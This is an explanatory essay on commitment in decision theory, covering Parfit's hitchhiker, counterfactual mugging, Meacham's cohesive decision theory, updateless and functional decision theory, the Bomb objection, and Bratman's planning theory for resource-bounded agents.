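# Committing to what an ideal decision rule would choose, and whether limited agents can do it

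## Commitments to a list and commitments to a procedure

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is a decision made now about how to act later. Decision theory is the study of which choices are rational given what an agent believes and wants, and game theory is the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Commitments matter because an act that looks best in advance may look bad when the time comes, and because other people often decide how to treat someone based on what they expect her to do.

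Suppose Ruth resolves never to pay a blackmailer, and Colin resolves always to do what it would have been best to have committed to. Both refuse if a blackmailer threatens them. Ruth refuses because that is what she resolved, and Colin because he works out that blackmailers have little reason to threaten people who have committed to refusing. Now suppose each of them is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is good at spotting liars offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. Ruth's resolution doesn't cover this case, but Colin's does. He pays once he is in town, because such drivers rescue people who will pay, and so it would have been best to have committed to paying.

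Ruth has made a commitment by list, stating in advance what she will do in particular situations. Colin has made a commitment by procedure. He will do whatever a stated decision rule outputs, and he works out the output when the situation arises. A list can have many entries, and some can be broad. If Ruth had also resolved to keep all her promises, she too would have paid the driver. Unlike Colin, though, she has to think of each entry beforehand.

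Colin's resolution comes almost word for word from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post on LessWrong, the online forum where many of the ideas in this debate first appeared. The post invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It admits that nobody has yet made clear exactly what this covers, and proposes settling the details after committing.

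### Committing and binding

Someone who decides tonight to get up early tomorrow has made a commitment, but she can still stay in bed in the morning. Binding is stronger because the agent makes a future action irrevocable now. The usual example, retold in the forum post *Precommitments*, is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens but cannot steer towards them.

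*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two things philosophers might mean when they say an agent can bind herself. She might have extra options, so that besides accepting or refusing the current offer, she can choose an act that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan, with no further choices. Or she might have extra willpower, so that she still faces every later choice but always does what she planned. Only the extra option is binding in the strict sense. Odysseus is bound in this sense because he is tied to the mast, whereas a sailor with free hands who relied on willpower would have a commitment.

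Penalties lie between the rope and the bare resolution. A person who expects a demand for $100 and wants to be sure of paying it can sign a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. Refusing would then cost her more than paying. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* explains that game theorists often count an agent as committed to avoiding an act when the penalty for it outweighs whatever she would gain from it. A bare resolution leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an agent who keeps one may have to do something that looks like a loss at that moment.

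Ropes and contracts also work better for committing to a list of actions than to a procedure. The crew had to know which movement to prevent, and the parties to a contract have to write down what triggers the penalty. It is harder to see how Colin could tie himself to an action he has not yet worked out, unless he changed the way he makes decisions altogether.

### Blackmail

Three cases recur in this literature, and each involves a predictor, an agent who forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. A lender who turns down applicants he expects to default is an everyday example. Philosophers often use an imaginary predictor called Omega, whose forecasts are perfect or nearly so.

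In the "great commitment" post's version of the blackmail case, Omega knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, and Omega makes it only after predicting that you will pay. If the threat costs $1, for example, Omega gains $99 from someone who pays and loses $1 on someone who refuses, so it leaves alone anyone it expects to refuse. Before any threat arrives, it is therefore better to be someone who would refuse. Once the threat has arrived, paying can be better, because exposure might hurt you by more than $100. Committing to refuse usually prevents the threat, but only if you are ready to accept exposure in the rare event that Omega predicts wrongly.

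### Parfit's hitchhiker

The desert case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the man cannot decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would be good for him, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To get the ride, he would have to become someone who would keep the promise.

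Most later writers use a version with higher stakes, called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his career reading faces. Once you reach the machine, you are safe whether or not you pay. An agent who would choose afresh at that point would keep the money, so Ekman predicts this and leaves the agent in the desert.

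The problem arises even if the driver reads faces only moderately well. Someone who values her life at $1,000,000 should be willing to pay the fare if being the kind of person who pays raises her chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised the last case. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents have reason not to change how they make decisions, gives the version with the simplest numbers. Omega, who can predict you perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega works out what you would have done on heads, and gives you $100 if you would have paid and nothing if you would have refused. You know all of this.

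A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. One example is "hand over $10 if Omega asks, and otherwise do nothing." A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking her observations into account. Here it gives heads and tails one half each. The two policies compare as follows under this prior.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
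|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying can be the better policy even if the coin isn't fair. If heads has probability *p*, the expected value of paying is 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 100 − 110*p* dollars, which is positive as long as *p* is below 10/11.

Now the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the $10. You are now certain of heads, so you know you can't get the $100. By your current beliefs, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing. An updateful agent chooses at each moment the act that is best by her current beliefs, so she refuses. An updateless agent pays, because she chooses the policy that is best by the prior and keeps to it after learning more. The two most widely held decision theories, causal and evidential, are both updateful. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is named after the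 other approach.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) used larger sums ($100 against $10,000, with an expected gain of $4,950 for the payer) and added a condition that is important for the comparison between Ruth and Colin. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed. By then it is too late to sign a contract with a penalty, which would have solved the problem, and unlike in the driver case, there is no promise to keep. In the discussion under the post, Nesov described two ways of being a payer anyway. You can commit to giving up the money in exactly the situation the post describes, or you can generalise such commitments and compute each decision on the spot.

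The cases differ in how much the agent has gained from her commitment by the time she must honour it. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because she is someone who pays. A person who refuses blackmail usually has nothing to honour, since the threat never comes. But the person who hands Omega $10 after heads has received nothing in return and never will. People who readily accept the updateless answer about the driver may therefore resist it in Omega's case without being obviously inconsistent.

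### What the rule requires, finding it out, and doing it

Colin's commitment can go wrong at several points, which are often conflated in arguments about commitments by procedure. There are separate questions about which action the procedure outputs in a given situation, whether the agent can identify that action, and whether she will then take it.

What the rule outputs depends partly on how it is defined. "What it would have been best to have committed to" does not specify whose beliefs determine what is best, or when the imagined commitment took place. A reader of the "great commitment" post raised the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The reader wondered whether making the great commitment meant being committed, from then on, to demanding $9 out of every $10. That would have been a good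 commitment against an opponent who foresees the demand and gives way, but not against one who has made the same commitment. Until someone specifies the rule further, Colin cannot tell what he has committed to, however careful or strong-willed he is.

An agent may be unable to apply a rule even when the rule is fully specified. A bounded agent has limited computation, time, memory and imagination. A chess player, for example, can know the rules perfectly and still be unable to work out the best move. All people are bounded agents, and on any realistic view artificial agents are too. Demski and colleagues regard it as infeasible to build a powerful agent by choosing its response to every possible observation in one big computation, and conclude that agents have to do some new work when a situation arises.

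*Precommitments* gives an example of what this work can involve. Mary objects to paying for factory farming but likes meat, and she resolves to judge each meal on its merits. At a restaurant she finds that she would need to know who supplies the meat, how they treat their animals, how much of her money would reach them and whether her order would change what the restaurant buys next. She doubts that the waiter can tell her, so she orders mushrooms. Then her friend offers her the rest of his steak, and she still hasn't decided whether to eat it when the bill arrives. Jane, who has the same values, has resolved to eat no animal products, so she only needs to know whether a dish contains any. Colin's approach differs slightly from Mary's, because he would ask what it would have been best to have committed to about restaurants. The answer might well be Jane's rule, but he would have to work that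 out too.

The post also claims that Mary will slip, because each exception she grants herself makes the next one easier. The problem here is acting on what she knows rather than finding it out, so the claim would hold even if she had perfect information about the supply chain. It is plausible enough, but Mary and Jane are invented, and the post gives no data on how often real people in Mary's position give way.

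The "great commitment" post adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill into a case where the rule's output is clear and quick to calculate but very hard to act on. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which Omega put there only because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times. Committing in advance to the left-hand box spares you near-certain hours of cleaning in exchange for a vanishingly small chance of burning to death, and most people accept worse odds than that to save an afternoon. So the rule's output is to take the left-hand box, even when the bomb is in it. The post treats whether a human being could bring herself to do this as an empirical question.

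Failures to find out what to do, or to do it, can be blamed on the agent rather than the rule. Parfit draws a similar distinction. If a man steals whenever he believes that he will escape detection, and the police keep catching him, he is incompetent at pursuing his own interest. Parfit calls this "a fault, not in S, but in me", where S is the theory that one should do what is best for oneself. Yet Parfit allows in the same passage that one might object to a theory because it is too difficult to follow. Someone deciding what to commit to has more reason to raise that objection than someone assessing a theory in the abstract, because she will get the results of her own attempt to follow the rule, including her mistakes.

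There are two main positions on these questions. On the first, an agent should commit to a procedure, and in every situation, foreseen or not, do what an ideal rule would have had her commit to beforehand. On the second, an agent with limited powers should commit to specific actions and plans, and should not reopen them without good reason. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz groups together several theories close to the first position, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory and Meacham's "cohesive" theory, on which one deliberately chooses the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou finds a similar division among philosophers who defend sticking to a plan even when one now prefers otherwise. Some argue that it is rational not to reconsider the plan, and others that it is rational to act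 on a way of deliberating that is beneficial to have.

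## The case for committing to what an ideal rule would have chosen

An early version of Colin's resolution, from an online discussion about excuses, was to act as if you had made any commitment you now wish you had made. Suppose Colin adopts it and plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each can gain in any one round by betraying the other. His partner betrays him and claims that her finger slipped. Colin wishes he had committed to punishing slips, so he punishes this one, and a partner who knows about his resolution won't bother with the excuse. If a grieving student asks for more time on an essay, he agrees, because he doesn't wish he had committed to refusing. He can reject one excuse and accept the other without having listed either beforehand.

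In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Elias Schmied makes a stronger claim for his "great commitment". He calls it good by definition, because it is a commitment to exactly those actions that it would have been good to commit to. He urges readers to make it immediately, on a count of three, before they need it.

### Meacham's rule

Meacham arrived at a similar idea through a dispute among philosophers. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads an agent into a disaster she can foresee. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in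 Eden, a loss of 10. One piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so whatever she does about the rest, she is slightly better off accepting the piece in front of her. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0.

Arntzenius and his co-authors attribute Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself. If she could bind herself, she could commit to accepting only the first hundred pieces, and standard theory would allow it. They conclude that the case doesn't count against the theory. Meacham disagrees, because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem with more options, and her success there doesn't justify bad advice in the original problem. He does accept that a result no theory could avoid without binding shouldn't count against a theory. So he looks for a rule that keeps Eve out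 of trouble even though she can't bind herself, and constructs one under which an agent performs the acts she would have bound herself to if she could.

In Meacham's draft of May 2009 this is "committal decision theory", and in the published paper it is "cohesive decision theory". The formula is the same in both:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of her credences (degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts available to her at the time. Each *wᵢ* is a possible world, a complete way things could turn out. iu(*wᵢ*) is her initial utility for that world, and ic(*wᵢ* : CS) is her initial credence in it on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The strategy's cohesive expected utility, CoEU, is found by multiplying these two numbers for each world and adding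 the results. The agent finds the strategy with the highest CoEU and performs the act it assigns to the problem she faces.

The colon in ic(*wᵢ* : CS) can stand for either of two ways of supposing that she follows a strategy. On the evidential version, the expression is an ordinary conditional probability, so a strategy gets credit even for good things that it indicates but doesn't cause. On the causal version, it gets credit only for what following it would bring about.

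Eve does better under this rule, but it doesn't fully protect her. No number of pieces is best, because one more is always slightly better, so Meacham counts any strategy that comes close enough to the maximum as acceptable. She may therefore stop after a hundred pieces. But at each piece some other acceptable strategy has her take it and stop later, so the rule never forbids her from going on. A definite plan protects her better here than this rule does. Meacham notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do forbid her from going on if she planned beforehand to stop at a particular point.

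Meacham considers three readings of "initial". Taken literally, ic is the first set of credences the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last. He prefers to read ic as the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which some philosophers think are the same for everyone and others think differ from person to person. The third reading, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, takes ic to be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. On the literal reading, Colin's choices today would depend on what he believed as a baby, while on the other two they would depend on credences that he may never have had and would need to work out.

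Meacham also offers a variant for an agent who is unsure what her initial credences were. She uses her current utilities, works out the value of each strategy under every set of initial credences she might have had, and averages the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each set is:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here cr and u are her current credences and utilities, and each icᵢ is a candidate for her initial credences. In the counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, suppose she is 60% confident that she initially thought the coin was fair and 40% confident that she initially gave heads a probability of 0.95. Paying is worth $45 on the first set of credences and −$4.50 on the second. The weighted average is 0.6 × $45 + 0.4 × (−$4.50) = $25.20, so she pays.

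Neither version requires the agent to have made an earlier commitment, and Meacham stresses that they don't require willpower, plans or foresight either. Like standard decision theory, each is a rule about which act to perform now. Someone who had never heard of commitment until Omega asked her for the $10 could still apply either one. Meacham therefore asks less of an agent than Schmied, who wants her to have made the great commitment beforehand and to feel bound by it.

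An agent who follows the rule still uses what she has learned. Her current credences are part of the decision problem, so a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief, such as taking an umbrella when she expects rain and leaving it when she doesn't. She uses her initial credences only to compare whole strategies.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replied that it depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means what standard decision theory prescribes, the questioner has assumed the theory in dispute. If it means what cohesive theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. Meacham says cohesive theory itself is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. This is a fair answer,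 but it makes his case vulnerable to any example in which the theory's prescription seems intolerable.

### The argument from winning

People who favour rules of this kind often point to results. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied's follow-up post, says that functional decision theory, whose slogan was "rationality is about winning", was originally motivated by the observation that agents who follow it seem to end up better off.

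A version of Newcomb's problem due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrates the argument. A small transparent box always contains $1,000. A large transparent box contains $1,000,000 if a nearly perfect predictor forecast that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. You look inside both, then take either both boxes or only the large one. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both, because whatever they see, both boxes hold $1,000 more than the large box alone. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find the large box empty and leave with $1,000. People who take only the large box, whatever they see in it, usually leave with $1,000,000.

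Gibbard and Harper argued that such results are no evidence about what is rational, because irrational people will get rich if a good predictor pays them for being irrational. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept causal decision theory. Comparing winnings can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the money is a reward for a good choice or a feature of an odd situation.

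Under the evidential version of cohesive theory, you take only the large box, even on the rare occasion when the predictor has made a mistake and you can see that the box is empty. You then get nothing instead of $1,000. Meacham lists this case among the counterintuitive consequences of his rule.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on timeless decision theory, a related theory. Demski and colleagues describe an updateless agent as asking what she would have wanted to commit to if she had considered that she might end up in this situation. They suggest thinking of this as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. In the counterfactual mugging, the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who would have seen tails can have $100. An agent who always chooses this way shouldn't need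 commitments, because she already does what she would have committed to.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

π\*(o) = argmax over a in Aₒ of Eₚ(u | π\*(o) = a)

The agent has made observation *o*, and Aₒ is the set of actions open to her. π\* is her own policy, so "π\*(o) = a" means roughly "when I observe *o*, I do *a*". Eₚ is the expected value according to her prior *p*, and *u* is her utility. "Argmax" picks out the action with the highest such expected value. The observation determines which actions are available and which part of her policy she is choosing, but she never uses it to revise *p*. An evidential decision theorist would first update *p* on *o* and then make the same comparison.

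Choosing one action at a time can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with herself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, you ask an agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase her memory of the choice, tell her this is her second turn and ask her to choose again. She knows throughout that she gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each.

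Suppose her prior gives probability *q* to her pressing red on the other turn, and her choice on this turn doesn't change that probability. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars. Red is better when

5*q* > 10(1 − *q*), which means that *q* > 2/3.

If *q* is 0.8, for instance, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent with these expectations presses red on both turns and collects $5, although she could have had $10. She presses red on each turn because she expects to press it on the other, and so her expectation comes true. The problem depends on her knowing which turn it is, since this gives her two different observations to respond to. If she couldn't tell the turns apart, a single choice would determine what she pressed on both, and UDT 1.0 would have her press green.

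Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of Eₚ(u | π\* = π)

Here Π is the set of all policies. The button-presser now compares four of them. Green on both turns is worth $10, red on both turns is worth $5, and each of the two mixed policies is worth nothing. She chooses green on both turns, whatever she previously expected herself to do. The drawback is a much longer list of options, since an agent with just thirty two-way choices has over a billion policies to compare.

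UDT 1.1 closely resembles Meacham's rule, because both select a complete plan using beliefs that the agent held, or should have held, before her observations. Meacham also sketches an extension to many agents. A "global" strategy would assign a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each agent would play her part in the best global strategy. He presents this as a way for different people to coordinate, much as cohesive theory lets one person coordinate her actions at different times.

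Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory in a 2017 paper. An agent who follows it asks what would be true if her decision process produced each possible output. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on how that process works, so she reasons that a different output would have meant a different forecast, even if the predictor made the forecast long ago and her choice cannot cause it. Schmied uses the name as an umbrella term for theories in the style of UDT. He describes cohesive theory as the closest academic relative of functional decision theory. He thinks the two make the same recommendations once they agree about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. He also claims that anyone who makes the great commitment has, for practical purposes, become a functional decision theorist.

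### Whether the commitment is good by definition

A claim close to Schmied's is true. Suppose Colin considers every situation he might face and works out, by his present beliefs, which actions he should commit to today to get the best result. If he can keep his commitments, then committing to those actions today is, almost by definition, the best he can do by those beliefs.

The great commitment also extends to whatever *would have been* good to commit to, which isn't limited to what is good today or by Colin's present beliefs. Suppose he first hears of the great commitment just after Omega's coin has landed heads and Omega has asked him for $10. Committing to pay would have been good for him before the toss, but by his present beliefs, doing so now would only cost him $10. He would do better to make the great commitment with an exception for this one demand. Schmied's advice to hurry, before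 such a situation arises, is therefore sensible, but if the great commitment were good by definition, it would be good whenever Colin made it.

A similar difficulty arises when a predictor has already acted. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Meacham's draft, the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born, and this time the agent can't see into the large box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and Colin is considering whether to commit to taking only the large box.

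| How Colin reckons the effect of committing today | Commit to the large box alone | Commit to both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| By what the commitment indicates | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| By what the commitment causes | Whatever is already in the large box | The same amount plus $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory, Colin should commit to taking only the large box, and according to causal decision theory, he should commit to taking both. A causal decision theorist could still say that it would have been good to commit to the large box before the forecast, but nobody could have made that commitment, because Colin did not yet exist. Whether the great commitment includes this earlier commitment depends on a theory of counterfactuals and on whether impossible commitments count, and the definition of the great commitment specifies neither.

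Schmied thinks people can mostly ignore this problem, since nobody was predicting their behaviour in enough detail before they made the great commitment. That seems right for most people, but it depends on which predictors exist. It would be false of an agent whose designers had tested many copies of her before she considered what to commit to.

An agent can also be penalised for the commitment itself. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who has made the great commitment, Colin loses the job even if he would have behaved exactly as the successful candidate does. No way of deciding is best in every environment, because for any method one can describe an environment where people are punished for using it. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that decision problems are fair, meaning that how well an agent does depends on what she would do and not on how she thinks. They consider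 it fair to punish agents for walking east, since an agent can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for being written in one programming language rather than another. They think that a proof that an agent has no reason to change how she decides will need some assumption of this kind.

Fairness is a reasonable idealisation for comparing decision theories, though people sometimes care how others think. Someone may prefer a friend who helps them without hesitation to one who first works out whether helping was worth committing to, even if both always help.

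Schmied's readers also noticed the risk of committing before settling the details. One wrote that, at the count of three, part of them began trying to make the commitment while another part screamed that doing so without thinking it through would be "extremely stupid". The reader has a point, because Schmied can guarantee that the great commitment is good only by leaving its content open until someone has found out what is good.

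### The Bomb objection

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show that functional decision theory gives intolerable advice. In Schmied's clearer version, you choose between a left-hand box with a bomb in it and a right-hand box with glitter in it. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you. Omega died long ago, and no one will ever predict your actions again. Taking the left-hand box therefore can't protect your reputation or earn you anything later, which are the usual reasons for keeping a commitment.

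Let *D* be how bad it is to burn to death and *C* how bad it is to spend hours cleaning. Omega errs once in 10²⁴ cases. Someone whose policy is to take the left-hand box even if she sees a bomb in it has an expected loss of *D*/10²⁴, because she meets a bomb only when Omega errs. Someone whose policy is to take the right-hand box loses almost exactly *C*. The left-hand policy is better as long as burning to death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning. If it is a billion times as bad, the left-hand policy has an expected loss of *C*/10¹⁵.

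Once the bomb is in front of you, you lose *D* if you take the left-hand box and *C* if you take the right-hand box, and the rule still recommends the left. Schmied reports that MacAskill and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog consider this a decisive objection, and that Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper, called such a recommendation "insane".

Defenders often answer that people who follow the rule almost never see the bomb. One commenter on Schmied's post said that functional decision theory is meant to shape which situations you get into, rather than to get the best result out of a given one. This explains why the policy looks good in advance, but MacAskill asked what to do once the bomb is there. Schmied, who supports the theory, agreed that its supporters need to answer that question.

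Another defence is that you, looking at the bomb, may be a detailed simulation Omega is running to predict what the real you will do. Taking the left-hand box would then spare the real you the cleaning, so if you accept this possibility, you have a reason to take that box even by your current beliefs. However, the defence works only if Omega predicts by simulation. Schmied left that detail out of his version as unnecessary, and Omega might equally rely on a brain scan or on long experience of people like you.

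Other defenders deny that you can treat the bomb's presence as fixed while you consider what to do. They argue that your decision process and Omega's forecast are connected parts of the same world, and that asking "but what if you are in the situation anyway?" ignores the connection. One commenter objected to Schmied's description of this as changing the past, arguing that your decision helps determine how probable the world with the bomb always was, much as people in a deterministic world determine a future that was always going to happen. This would be a strong reply if Omega were infallible, since nobody who takes the left-hand box would ever see a bomb in it. But Omega is fallible in this story, so there is a consistent, though improbable, world in which you take the left-hand box and burn. The objection is about what you should do if you are in that world.

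Even if you find the case for the rule persuasive, you might hesitate to stake your life on it. A commenter pointed out that you would have to be extremely confident in your decision theory to take the left-hand box. Suppose again that death is a billion times as bad as cleaning, and that you can compare the stakes across decision theories, which philosophers dispute. Taking the left-hand box is better by about one afternoon's cleaning if functional decision theory is right, and worse by a death if ordinary reasoning from your current beliefs is right. To favor the left-hand box, you would need to be a billion times more confident in functional decision theory than in ordinary reasoning, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence in a contested philosophical theory. Omega can foresee that you will hedge like this and will therefore put the bomb in the box, but you will lose only the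 afternoon.

One reader supplied a different ending to Schmied's story, in which the agent concludes that her commitment must have been weaker than she thought. This conclusion is more reasonable than it may look. Suppose you were committed but, before the game, thought there was one chance in a million that you would give way and take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. If you would give way, Omega almost certainly put the bomb there. If you wouldn't, the probability that it did so is only one in 10²⁴. Seeing the bomb should therefore persuade you, at odds of about 10¹⁸ to one, that you will break your commitment and take the right-hand box, though it doesn't show that you ought to.

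### Loyalty or rationality

Schmied responds by no longer claiming that taking the left-hand box is rational. He proposes to leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and to have a separate "commitment theory" cover how we should force our future selves to be irrational. On this account, the agent who takes the left-hand box is loyal to her past self. In his telling, she weeps, rages at Omega and reaches for the right-hand box, then finds that she can't betray the person who made the commitment. His recommendations match those of functional decision theory, but a sceptic can adopt them without believing anything strange about alternative realities or the past.

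This makes the act easier to understand, since people do sometimes die out of loyalty. It is less clear why loyalty should have so much authority here. A friend can release you from a promise to her when keeping it would be disastrous for you, and if you made the promise to yourself, you can release yourself. Facing the bomb, you have every reason to do so. Schmied could correctly reply that a commitment you could release yourself from would not have influenced Omega. But this reply relies again on the argument from the policy's advantages, which the appeal to loyalty was supposed to make easier to accept.

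Wei Dai objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too early. He thought that working out what is rational is a central part of working out what we should do, and matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. He saw no reason to concede that we should make our future selves irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. Dai worried that this would win more converts in the short run but cause more confusion later, and asked whether Schmied had tried the approach in conversation. Schmied hadn't, so it remains a guess that people who reject functional decision theory would find commitment theory easier to accept.

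A reader of Schmied's newsletter defended the division that Dai wanted to avoid, arguing that the best decision procedure to adopt need not output the rational act. The reader compared this to a conflict in debates about utilitarianism. An act utilitarian judges each act by its own consequences. A rule utilitarian judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences, even when breaking one would do more good. On the reader's view, it could be rational to make the great commitment and irrational to keep it when the bomb is there. Schmied disagreed. He thinks that the apparently irrational act is the correct one, and that defenders of functional decision theory have failed to explain why it is correct because the explanation requires metaphysics. He had already admitted in a footnote to the original post that he prefers a different account to commitment theory.

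Meacham's theory has the form Dai was asking for, since an agent who follows it never has to make herself irrational. But at least on the evidential version, it makes burning to death the rational choice in Bomb. Schmied can grant that this choice looks irrational and still recommend the commitment. That is harder for Meacham, because he asks us to accept his rule to the extent that its prescriptions seem intuitively correct.

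## The case for committing to specific actions and plans

Colin has more to work out than Ruth whenever something happens, and he may have to act before he has finished. People who favour committing to specific actions think an agent with limited powers should settle some questions early, while she has time to think, and then not reopen them.

### Plans as a way of saving thought

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, gave this argument its best-known form. On his planning theory, intentions are parts of larger plans, and plans guide an agent's later reasoning as well as her actions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, then used the theory to design an artificial agent. They grant that an agent with unlimited powers might compute, at each instant, which available act has the highest expected utility. But a real agent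 needs time to calculate, and the longer she takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine her starting assumptions.

Suppose an agent has planned to attend a meeting. She no longer has to weigh whether to go. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes in the rest of her planning that she will be there.

Plans of this kind have definite content, but they are partial. An agent may decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. Details about the distant future are often not worth settling yet, because she doesn't know enough to settle them well. Leaving details open also makes it easier to fit plans together. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't consistently plan to buy the book with cash, but she can still plan to buy it, since she might use a credit card.

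In the 1988 design, a "compatibility filter" first checks whether the agent could take a new option and still carry out her existing plans. Only the options that pass go on to full deliberation. The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it has to be crude. It might reject whatever overlaps in time or place with something she already intends to do. A crude filter sometimes passes options that conflict with her plans and sometimes blocks options that don't. Bratman and colleagues think an imperfect filter can still be useful. Jane, who eats no animal products, uses a filter like this when she reads a menu.

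*Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* defends the stronger claim that a realistic agent should choose her actions by choosing plans that contain them, and that she cannot make finding the optimal plan her objective. If so, Colin is looking for something that an agent like him can't generally expect to find.

### When to reopen a plan

An agent who constantly reconsidered her plans would save no thought by having them. But any agent makes plans with incomplete knowledge, so she can't treat them as irrevocable either. The 1988 design therefore includes a "filter override", a set of conditions under which she seriously considers an option that conflicts with her plan. If an option meets one of these conditions, she suspends the conflicting part of the plan and weighs it against the option, though she may still decide to keep the plan.

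Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when she reconsiders her plan because an incompatible option comes up, and bold when she doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns up the contrast | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
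| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because the deliberation costs more than she gains |
| She could repair the old tube, but it is likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, because the deliberation changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No, because she misses a cheap improvement |
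| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would keep her from important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie does something she would have rejected if she had thought about it, and she is right not to have thought about it. Someone who assessed only the act would call it a mistake, but carrying on was better given the time and effort that deliberating would have taken.

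No design can get all six cases right. To reconsider only when it will lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would have to know in advance how her deliberation will come out, and then she wouldn't need to deliberate. Her designers have to choose a general setting. If picture tubes are expensive, she should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one, even though she will sometimes waste her time. If two kinds of tube hardly differ, she should ignore the choice between them. Making her less cautious to avoid wasted deliberation also makes her more likely to miss worthwhile changes. The paper makes a good argument that limited agents need some resistance to reconsidering, but it relies on invented cases and has no measurements, so it doesn't show how much resistance they need.

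### Keeping to a decision without a rope

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) asks how a mere decision can give an agent a reason to do anything. His modern Ulysses is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He now prefers dinner with Penelope but expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him, so he decides in advance to wave and walk on.

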